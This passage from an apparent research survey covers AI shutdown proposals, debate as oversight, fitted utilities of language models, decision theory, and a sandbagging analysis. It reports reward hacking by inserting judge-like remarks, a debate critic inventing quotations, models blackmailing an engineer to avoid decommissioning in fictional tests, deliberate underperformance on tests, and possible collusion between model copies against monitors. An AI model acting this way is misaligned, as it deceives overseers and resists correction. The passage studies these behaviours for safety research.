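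Thorstad is probably right about this, but DReST needs the same kind of generalisation, from coin-collecting and multiple-choice questions to an agent that could copy itself to another server. Thornley expects POST to generalise better than good values would, because it is simple and trainers can easily check how long a trajectory was. The team intends to test that by comparing POST with other training targets. A trained model also may not have preferences stable enough for any of these theorems to apply.

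### What a laboratory could use now

A laboratory should not make shutdown depend on the model's consent. It can run the model on machines that operators can stop from outside, without giving the model access to the controls. The same controls should cover every process and additional agent that the model starts, since neither utility indifference nor POST covers these. It also takes little effort to tell a model how to comply with a shutdown request and that the request overrides its task. Developers can then measure how often it complies.

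The off-switch game can help a laboratory decide when to require human approval. Like the accuracy curves in RAND's duels, the error rate *e* can be measured, for instance by putting known good and bad actions into a reviewer's queue. The laboratory can then work out whether review is helping and where better reviewers would be worth the money. It should not let the system alone decide when to ask, as the Oversight Game does, because an overconfident system would ask too rarely. Software can require approval for a fixed list of dangerous actions, and a trained control layer can request it for others. Garber and colleagues' results are a reason to have the system show reviewers everything relevant it has found, and then to check that it defers more often.

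DReST is ready for larger experiments. The language-model training needed only 2,048 prompts, with 32 runs of each, so a laboratory could try DReST on a stronger model that uses a computer and has real opportunities to delay shutdown. The most informative results would be how often the model interferes with shutdown when it samples its answers, how well it does ordinary work, and whether it gives something up to protect any agents it creates.

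## Debate between AI systems as a method of oversight

A laboratory can use the off-switch game to see how much harm a reviewer's mistakes do, but the game does not make the reviewer better. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed helping the reviewer by having AI systems debate each other. Two systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A judge, who may know far less than either system, decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning, which makes the game zero-sum.

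The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a system that lies will usually lose to one that points out the lie, and honesty is the best strategy for both.

The judge does not have to understand the whole subject. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system submits a large change to a program, and the other claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step. The second disputes a step that relies on an outside library, and the answer depends on which version of the library the company uses. A person can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

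### Narrowing a lie to one number

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 0 to 31. The right answer is 11, but one system, the proposer, says 12. The other system, the critic, asks for separate counts for the two halves of the range. The two counts have to add up to 12, so at least one is wrong, and the critic picks a half with a wrong count. They split that half in the same way and continue until only one number is left.

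| Range | Primes claimed | Actual primes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 31 | 12 | 11 |
| 16 to 31 | 6 | 5 |
| 24 to 31 | 3 | 2 |
| 24 to 27 | 1 | 0 |
| 26 to 27 | 1 | 0 |
| 27 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check that the counts add up at each step and that 27 is 3 × 9. Searching 32 numbers this way takes five rounds, and searching a billion takes about thirty. The critic's job is much harder, because it has to know which half contains the false count.

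### The theorem and its assumptions

Irving and colleagues proved that if both systems play perfectly, a judge working in polynomial time can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. In polynomial time, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, but with no limit on time.

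Without a debate, the same judge can answer only questions it has time to solve or, if one system supplies a solution, questions whose solutions are quick to check. Debate goes further because every problem in PSPACE is equivalent to asking whether the first player in some game can always reach a final position that passes a quick check, however the opponent replies. The proposer moves first, the critic replies, and the judge checks the final position. If the answer is yes, a perfect proposer wins against any critic, so one game between perfect players settles a question about all possible games.

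The theorem assumes a good deal about everyone involved:

- The judge carries out the final check correctly every time.
- Both debaters have unlimited computing power, so a critic can find any flaw that exists.
- Each debater cares only about winning, so the two never collude.
- Training produces perfect play. The theorem describes the result of such play and does not show that any training method leads to it.

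Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies and left the question of whether debate works with real judges to experiments. Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time when it saw six random pixels. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time. That rate fell to 74.4 per cent when the liar did not have to name its false digit in advance. The debaters could not lie about the pixels themselves, which gave the honest side an advantage it would not have in an ordinary argument.

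### When nobody can find the flaw

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate with people. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* how one debater defended the right answer to a physics question and another defended a wrong one. One question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it does not). The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

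The early debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, steered the discussion away from weak points, and changed what they meant when challenged. As in the first prisoner's dilemma experiment, real people did not produce the result the theory predicted.

The team responded by making debaters argue about one disputed claim at a time. It also let them question copies of their opponent that could not confer, so an opponent who kept changing the meaning of a word would probably contradict itself. In debates between humans, a teammate played the copy. These changes helped, but in 2020 the team reported a problem it could not fix, which it called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can give a long argument that contains a mistake neither side can find.

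Suppose the proposer claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Both sides know from a quick test that the number has factors, but not what they are. The proposer divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. At least one of these claims is false, but the critic can only guess which, because finding out would require narrowing down the factors, and RSA encryption depends on that being impractical.

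If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a critic who guesses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. When the critic guesses wrong, it challenges a correct step, and the judge cannot tell the flawed argument from an honest one. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that the critic has unlimited computing power.

### Two revised protocols

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a debate that an honest system can win with a practical amount of computing, even against a dishonest system with vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The programmer in the earlier example would have to document why every part of the code works. The essay *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long for an AI system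 to produce, even when the system's own reasoning was short.

The 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, again narrows the dispute but gives the critic an easier job. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims, and the critic only has to estimate the probability that each is true. The proposer then picks a subclaim and bets that the critic's estimate is too high or too low. If it is right about the direction, it gains the size of the error, and otherwise it loses that amount. The two sides then repeat the process on that subclaim, and a person judges the last one.

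Suppose a claim depends on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. The critic gives each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true and the whole claim no chance. The proposer picks a subclaim and bets that 90 per cent is too low. On average it gains nothing, because it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once. An honest proposer whose ten subclaims are all true would gain 0.1 every time, so over many debates honest proposers gain more, even though nobody finds the false subclaim.

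The advantage shrinks as an argument needs more of its steps to be right. With 100 subclaims, the critic can reject a true conclusion by doubting each subclaim by only 1 per cent, and it loses only 0.01 by doing so. The theorem therefore requires the argument to be ρ-stable, which means that whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong. An argument that needs all of its 100 subclaims has a ρ of 100.

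Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, in a case where two-thirds of them do. A critic would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn the claim, so ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

If the proposer has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it, its best strategy is provably to tell the truth. If it has only an unstable argument, it can lose even when it is right. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims to avoid rewarding false ones. The guarantee covers only average payoffs, so the result of any single debate can be wrong.

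According to the theorem, a critic with not much more computing power than a dishonest proposer can still beat it, provided the proposer makes few subclaims at a time. The proof's upper bound on the critic's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. A trained critic might need far less computation, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

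The original main theorem was also wrong, because it defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities. Three other researchers found and corrected the error, and are co-authors of the July 2026 version.

### Experiments with language models

Early experiments on debate used questions about short stories. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave judges limited time with the story and found that debates of one or two turns did not help them. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, allowed longer debates, and let the judge ask questions. Debate then worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that Michael's team attributed the different result to these changes.

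Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between language models also helped judges who could not see the story. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues let the judge see everything the debaters saw, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer alone. Much of the early success may therefore have come from debaters quoting passages that the judge could not otherwise read. Quoting would not help a judge who has all the facts but cannot follow the reasoning, which is the main problem in overseeing very capable systems.

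Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested judges who could see the whole problem. A strong model wrote a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. The table shows how much the critic improved a weaker judge's verdicts compared with consultancy. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

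| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The first Qwen result fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect, so a single critique provided most of the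 benefit.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, and each judge chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. The AI results here are for judges that were not instructed to hold a particular belief.

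| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The AI judges probably already knew many of the answers, so debate had little to add.

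The improvement for people looks larger than it was because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. As a group, they initially did worse than chance, so random guessing would have raised their accuracy to 50 per cent. A separate group that heard from a single adviser finished at 48.8 per cent, about 9 points below the debate group. Accuracy after debate was still far below the 90 per cent that Barnes's team wanted. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised it to 65.3 per cent.

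### Training with debate

In those experiments the judge's verdict had no effect on the debaters, but the original proposal was to train them on it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) trained debaters this way on mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was correct, and its verdicts were the reward. The researchers kept the answer key out of the main training runs so they could use it to measure how much the judge was fooled.

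Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell because of over-optimisation. The model learned to insert remarks written as if by the judge, and nearly a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its answers contained them. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed close to that. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that and training without a critic.

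The stability is worth more than the extra two points, because a developer with no answer key does not know when to stop training.

The critic did not become honest, however. Its reward rose whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. At first it followed an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely conceded anything. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. A critic trained with the answer key to persuade the judge of the truth improved only slowly. It is therefore unclear whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least with these judges.

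### From theorem to safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, outlines one for a system trained to be honest through debate. As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, the argument depends on debate providing a reward that developers can trust, and on assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments. Convergence means that training settles on good play. Exploration matters because training can reward only behaviour that the system tries.

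Writing the argument out this way turns a theorem into a table of claims that a developer would have to support before relying on debate. Two of the claims are about what happens after training.

| Claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answers earn the most when both sides play well | Proved | Holds on average, for stable arguments and a reliable final judge |
| The system can find stable arguments for the questions that matter | Unsupported | Plausible where many studies point the same way, doubtful for long chains of reasoning |
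| The judge gets the final step right | Measured, with mixed results | People reached 57.6 per cent on whole debates, and critics fooled weak AI judges |
| Debate gives a more accurate reward | Measured | Holds for some models on mathematics, code and puzzles |
| Training converges on good play | Measured in mathematics | Win rates settled down, but the critic was not honest |
| The system explores enough in training | Unsupported | One mild test, described below |
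| The system stays honest after release | Unsupported | These experiments did not follow a model into use |
| Occasional wrong answers do no serious harm | Unsupported in general | Depends on the use |

The proof covers only the first of the safety case's eight claims. As with Hitch's ten best guesses, the chance that all eight are true can be far lower than the chance that any single one is. Because every claim has to hold, the safety case is an unstable argument by the standard of the 2025 theorem, with a ρ of 8.

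The claim about exploration is probably the hardest to test. Kenton and colleagues told some models to give wrong answers and found that training soon taught them to ignore the instruction. This is encouraging, but a model that has learned to mislead people might be much harder to correct than one following a prompt. A model that knows it is in training might also avoid trying the behaviour its developers want to reward. The AI Security Institute lists the effect of such awareness on debate as an open question.

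A developer can already check some of the other claims before using debate on a new task. It can use problems with known answers to measure whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and read the transcripts to see whether the judge verifies the critic's points. Adding a critic is unlikely to help if either check fails. If both succeed, one short critique may be enough, though the developer would still have no direct evidence about tasks whose answers nobody can check.

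## Treating a trained model as a rational agent

The off-switch game, Thornley's shutdown theorem and the proofs about debate all describe an AI system by its preferences, and often by the probabilities it assigns to events. But nobody writes preferences into a model directly. Olaf Helmer asked Kenneth Arrow in what sense nations have utilities, and the same question arises for a trained model.

### The axioms and the money pump

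Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem puts four conditions on an agent's preferences among gambles:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or values them equally.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.

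An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it maximised expected utility. Continuity gives a way to find the utilities. We can set the best outcome at 100 and the worst at 0. If the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, B has a utility of 70. People often break these conditions, and the usual choices from Ellsberg's urn break a condition closely related to independence.

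The main argument that a capable agent should satisfy the axioms of rational choice is that an agent that violates them could lose money for nothing. Suppose an AI system rents servers for a company. It prefers server A to B because A is faster, B to C because B is cheaper, and C to A because C is more reliable. It starts with C and will pay $10 to switch to a server it prefers. It therefore pays to switch from C to B, from B to A, and from A back to C, and has spent $30 to end up with the server it started with.

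| Trade | Gives up | Gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | B | $10 |
| 2 | B | A | $20 |
| 3 | A | C | $30 |

The system is back where it started, but with $30 less, and a trader could repeat the cycle indefinitely. An agent with transitive preferences would refuse at least one of the trades.

A similar trick seems to work on agents with incomplete preferences, such as the POST agents that Thornley wants to train. Suppose such an agent has no preference between A and B, or between B and A with a $10 surcharge. It might swap A for B and then B for the surcharged A, losing $10 for nothing.

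### What the argument leaves open

Thornley has pointed out that an agent can escape this trap by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the ordinary A, it refuses the surcharged one. The agent can keep its incomplete preferences without being exploited, so avoiding sure losses does not require a utility function.

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, raised another objection in 2018. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, because the function can assign 1 to the exact sequence of events in which the system does what it does and 0 to every other sequence. By that standard, even a program that prints random digits is coherent. To predict anything, a theorist must also assume what the system's preferences are about, such as money or staying switched on.

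Defenders reply that useful work pushes a system towards consistent trade-offs between things people care about. Suppose the server system spends $500 to prevent an hour of downtime at one site but won't spend $100 to prevent an hour at another. Moving the $500 to the second site could prevent five hours instead of one. Training that rewards total running time on a fixed budget will reduce such gaps until the system acts as if it had a single exchange rate between dollars and hours. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) likewise expect that the pressure to make AI systems economically valuable will make their choices more coherent.

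This reply is convincing about the things a reward measures, in the kinds of situation that training covers, but much less convincing about everything else. For example, a system could trade off money against time perfectly and still have no settled preference about being shut down.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how coherent language models' preferences are. They wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times. A program chose the most informative of the 124,750 possible pairs, because asking about all of them would have been expensive.

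The team then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 73 per cent of the time.

These utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Among the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the one with the servers, whereas coin flips would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When the team asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility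 more than 60 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence that large models rank outcomes consistently when asked. But cycles are likely only among outcomes of similar value, and almost anyone would prefer the kayak to the asteroid. A model that only reported what people tend to prefer would also have few cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found that different models' utilities become more alike as the models grow, and suspect that overlapping training text causes this. The open-ended questions come closer to testing whether utilities guide behaviour, and the fitted utilities failed to predict up to 40 per cent of the choices there.

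In one experiment, the team tried to change a model's utilities by training Llama-3.1-8B to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, but the share of open questions on which it picked its highest-utility option fell from 36.6 to 30 per cent. The model's stated preferences were therefore easy to change, but most of its open choices did not follow them before or after training.

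### Order, wording and promises

When two outcomes were close in value, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome had that label. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question does not allow it. Treating such answers as a 50–50 split made the utilities fit the models' other choices much better, which supports this interpretation. A sharper test would be to improve one option slightly. An indifferent model should then choose the improved option whether it is labelled "A" or "B", while a model that keeps answering "A" has either a habit of choosing that label or the kind of incomplete preference that Thornley wants. The difference matters in use because an assistant usually sees its options in only one order.

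GPT-4o's utilities changed little when the team translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or rephrased them. But in Touchent's nuclear scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes launched in English and never in Japanese. These results come from different models and tasks, but they would be compatible even if they didn't, because a ranking of 500 outcomes can stay almost the same across languages while one dangerous choice reverses.

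A model that wanted rewards the way employees want pay might try harder if promised one. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) tested this in 240 runs with two models and 60 tasks that a program could check. Wording about incentives had no detectable effect on success. Giving the models more resources for difficult tasks raised success on the hardest group from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost. The models may already have been trying as hard as they could, or they may have given no weight to the promises. In either case, a developer would do better to pay for more computing than to write a motivational prompt.

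### Newcomb's problem

Theories of rational agents also need a rule for turning preferences into choices, and causal and evidential decision theory give different rules. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives the usual version. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. An agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very accurate predictor has already put the $1 million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

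Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Under evidential decision theory, the choice is evidence about the prediction, so taking only the opaque box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both has an expected value of $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. Under causal decision theory, the agent should take both, because the choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box and taking both adds $1,000 whatever that box contains.

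In practice, a developer who tests a copy of a model before deciding how much access to give the model is in roughly the predictor's position.

The benchmark DTBench has 537 questions about problems of this kind, most of them written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. According to the research group Epoch AI, 407 have objectively correct answers and the other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory.

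But the models may not be following that theory. The essay *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* also asked them about a case in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking is harmless. A simple evidential reasoner would not smoke, because smoking is a sign of the lesion. The models took one box and chose to smoke, a combination that fits neither theory in its simple form. It does fit functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. It would also fit a model that was trained on many discussions of both puzzles and repeated the popular answers.

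### Playing against a similar model

Kundu and colleagues tested models' choices rather than their opinions. Nine models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar their partner was, from 0 to 100 per cent. Six always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of ten trials at 80 per cent similarity but never at 100. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

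In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperation as the best way to raise their own score and seldom mentioned the two players' combined score. A selfish agent following evidential decision theory would reason the same way. However, three models also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and some cooperated less when the prompt described the same score as a measure of difference.

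Even a perfectly consistent model would be hard to interpret. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's version of the game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. A model that treats "50 per cent similar" as an even chance that its partner will make the same choice still needs an assumption about what the partner does otherwise.

| If the partner does not match, it | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Best choice | Similarity needed to cooperate |
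|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | 1.5 | 1 | Cooperate | Above 33% |
| Does the opposite | 1.5 | 2.5 | Defect | Above 67% |

Most of the models' reasoning used the first assumption, but a few examples used the second. Two models with identical preferences could therefore choose differently, and someone who saw only the choices might conclude that one was less cooperative. Flood and Dresher had a similar problem in 1950, because they knew what their players earned but not what the players valued.

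### Mechanism design for AI

Economists have long dealt with people whose preferences they cannot observe. In mechanism design, they look for rules, such as those of an auction, that lead self-interested people with private information to do what the designer wants. Bergemann and Morris, who received one of the Alignment Project's first grants, work with Koh to apply this approach to AI systems whose preferences and abilities are both unknown.

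The economists offer two interpretations of an AI system's preferences. The first is literal and equates preferences with rewards. The second treats preferences as shorthand for coherent choices, so a system has preferences if it behaves as though it were maximising something. On this view, a developer doesn't need a theory of a model's inner workings, just as an auctioneer doesn't need a theory of the brain to raise money from bidders. The economists add that the preferences usually depend on the instructions, so one model may need a different utility function for each prompt.

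One of their results concerns sandbagging, in which a system deliberately does badly on a test. They assume a capable system can imitate a weaker one but not the reverse. A company tests a model and then decides which actions to permit. If more capable models are also better aligned, the company can give high scorers more freedom, because weak, badly aligned models can't fake a high score and strong, well-aligned ones have no reason to fake a low one. In the economists' analysis, the company then does as well as if it knew each system's abilities and aims.

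If more capable models are worse aligned, the company would want to restrict models that score high. Capable models would respond by scoring low, so the test would be useless for setting permissions, and the best policy is to give every model the same permissions. A developer who plans to loosen restrictions after a test therefore needs separate evidence about whether alignment improves or declines with capability.

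Some of the other results use rewards that the designer can give in any amount without losing anything. These results are harder to apply in training, where a reward may change the preferences the designer was relying on. Su's experiment gives little reason to expect that promising rewards after training would work either. Permissions are safer because software can enforce them whatever a model prefers.

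### Character instead of goals

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, propose a different way to predict what models do. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they argue that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many kinds of character, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. To predict the assistant's behaviour, one asks what a character like that would do, as a reader might ask about a person in a novel. The researchers say they are unsure how complete this account is.

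The best evidence about training comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Earlier Claude models had sometimes misbehaved in fictional tests, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

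| Additional training data | Size in tokens (short pieces of text) | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Claude behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | about 29 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | 1% |
| Claude advises users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Showing the reasons for the right behaviour helped much more than showing the behaviour itself, which helped only a little. The advice data worked as well as a set 28 times larger, even though the user faced the dilemma in those conversations and Claude only gave advice. The result depended heavily on the quality of that advice. When Claude did not rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate was 19 per cent.

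In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and had nothing to do with blackmail.

We would expect this if training shapes a character, but it doesn't rule out goals, since the same data could have changed a utility function that covers both giving advice and acting. A utility function is harder to reconcile with one version of the sabotage test, in which Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. A single utility function over outcomes should give the same answer under any name.

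The blackmail itself, however, looked like ordinary planning. In one example, the model reasoned that being decommissioned would prevent it from achieving its goal, and that it should therefore use an executive's affair as leverage. Soares and colleagues had used the same reasoning to predict resistance to shutdown. The two views may therefore describe different stages, with the character affecting which goal a model adopts in a situation and expected-utility reasoning describing how it pursues that goal. If so, the shutdown theorems still matter, but a laboratory cannot assume that it has only one agent to apply them to.

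### How far the training carries over

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit, but training on the advice data did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. The researchers warn that they worked mostly with smaller models and that these methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit a flawed reward.

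Seven months later, Lindsey, who co-wrote the persona paper, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The May experiments show that training on some data generalizes much better than training on other data, but not that any of it generalizes far enough.

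After training fails, someone who thinks models have goals can say that it taught the wrong goal, and someone who thinks in terms of character can say that it selected the wrong character. Neither explanation helps a developer prevent the failure unless someone uses it to predict beforehand where training will fail.

### Decisions that depend on the answer

If fitted utilities predict a model's actions, a laboratory could test for dangerous preferences by asking a few thousand questions. If behaviour depends more on the character a situation brings out, the laboratory has to run the model in many settings, with different names, tools and instructions. To find out which approach works, it can fit utilities to a model's answers and check whether they predict what the model does when the same outcomes are at stake in a task. Reading the model's reasoning will help less than it used to, because,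 as Lindsey reports, Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing down its reasoning than earlier models.

The answer also affects what to put in the training data. A developer who sees a model mainly as a maximiser will put most of their effort into the reward. Kutasov and colleagues' results support putting some of that effort into explanations and varied situations. They found that even adding tools the model had no use for made safety training work slightly better. A developer can do this without accepting the whole persona theory, because it takes little effort and they can use a separate audit to check whether it worked.

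A third decision is whether one copy of a model should monitor another. Unlike debaters, a monitor and the model it watches are not in a zero-sum game unless the developer gives them opposing rewards. In Kundu's experiment, six of the nine models cooperated fully with partners they believed were similar enough. They were only playing for points, so this is weak evidence that they would help each other evade oversight. But using a different model as the monitor, or hiding which model it is watching, may not prevent such cooperation. When Kundu and colleagues let models read each other's reasoning and judge similarity for themselves, the models consistently rated each other as very similar.

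## What an untested model can be used for

Thornley's shutdown theorem, the debate proofs and the economists' results on sandbagging rest on assumptions about trained models that researchers have only begun to check. RAND's analysts spent decades in a similar position, because they had no real nuclear war to compare their models with. Some of them wrote frankly about what an untested model is good for.

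### The question and the model

In *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959), Edward Quade, Paxson's deputy on the bombing study, advised analysts above all to care about the question and not the model, because an analyst who starts with a favourite model tends to answer whatever question it can handle. Quade also wanted analysts to go over a problem several times, and to invent new options as well as eliminate bad ones. Paxson had dropped intermediate bases from the model, so no search of the model's options could have found anything like the ground-refuelled system that later came out best in the basing study.

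In *Some Problems Associated with Systems Analysis* (1966), Quade separated difficulties that come with the problem, such as choosing a measure of effectiveness, from those the analyst introduces, such as bias. Quade still thought systems analysis offered officials more than older methods did.

Ralph Strauch, a RAND defence analyst, was harsher in *A Critical Assessment of Quantitative Methodology as a Policy Analysis Tool* (1974). He called a problem "squishy" if no mathematical formulation captures it unambiguously. A formulation of such a problem may look solid but fails when someone relies on it. Deterring a government is a squishy problem, much more so than scheduling an airlift.

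Strauch divided an analysis into formulating the problem, doing the mathematics and interpreting the result. Anyone competent can check the mathematics without trusting the analyst. Formulation and interpretation depend on judgement, and mathematical theory doesn't help with either. Strauch wrote that expecting the method itself to guarantee valid results is like expecting a type of paintbrush to guarantee fine paintings. He therefore wanted reviewers to pay more attention to formulation and interpretation and be less strict about technique.

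He also distinguished between using a model as a surrogate and using it as a perspective. An engineer who calculates a trajectory from Newton's laws uses them as a surrogate, treating the problem in the model as the real one. An analyst can instead use a model as a perspective, to organise what they know about a problem, including things the model leaves out. Ellsberg's critical risk is useful as a perspective because it draws attention to the danger of exposed missiles. But a government that used it as a surrogate might start a war because someone's estimate of the risk had passed 30 per cent.

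Strauch's advice is sound but hard to enforce. If a conclusion depends on an analyst's judgement, a client who doubts the conclusion has little to check.

### Hodges's six uses

James Hodges, who also worked at RAND, offered more definite tests in his 1991 paper *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*. He called a model "bad" if it conflicts with data, is grossly implausible in some respect, or has no adequate data for or against it. Most combat models were bad in this sense. Hodges found six legitimate uses for such models, each with its own test.

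| Use | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Showing where the Air Force's broken and usable parts are | Whether the program reads and summarises the data correctly |
| Part of an automatic system | Controlling how fast cars join a motorway | Whether the whole system works |
| A fortiori argument | Rejecting a weapon that fails in an easy simulation | Whether reality is harder in the ways that matter |
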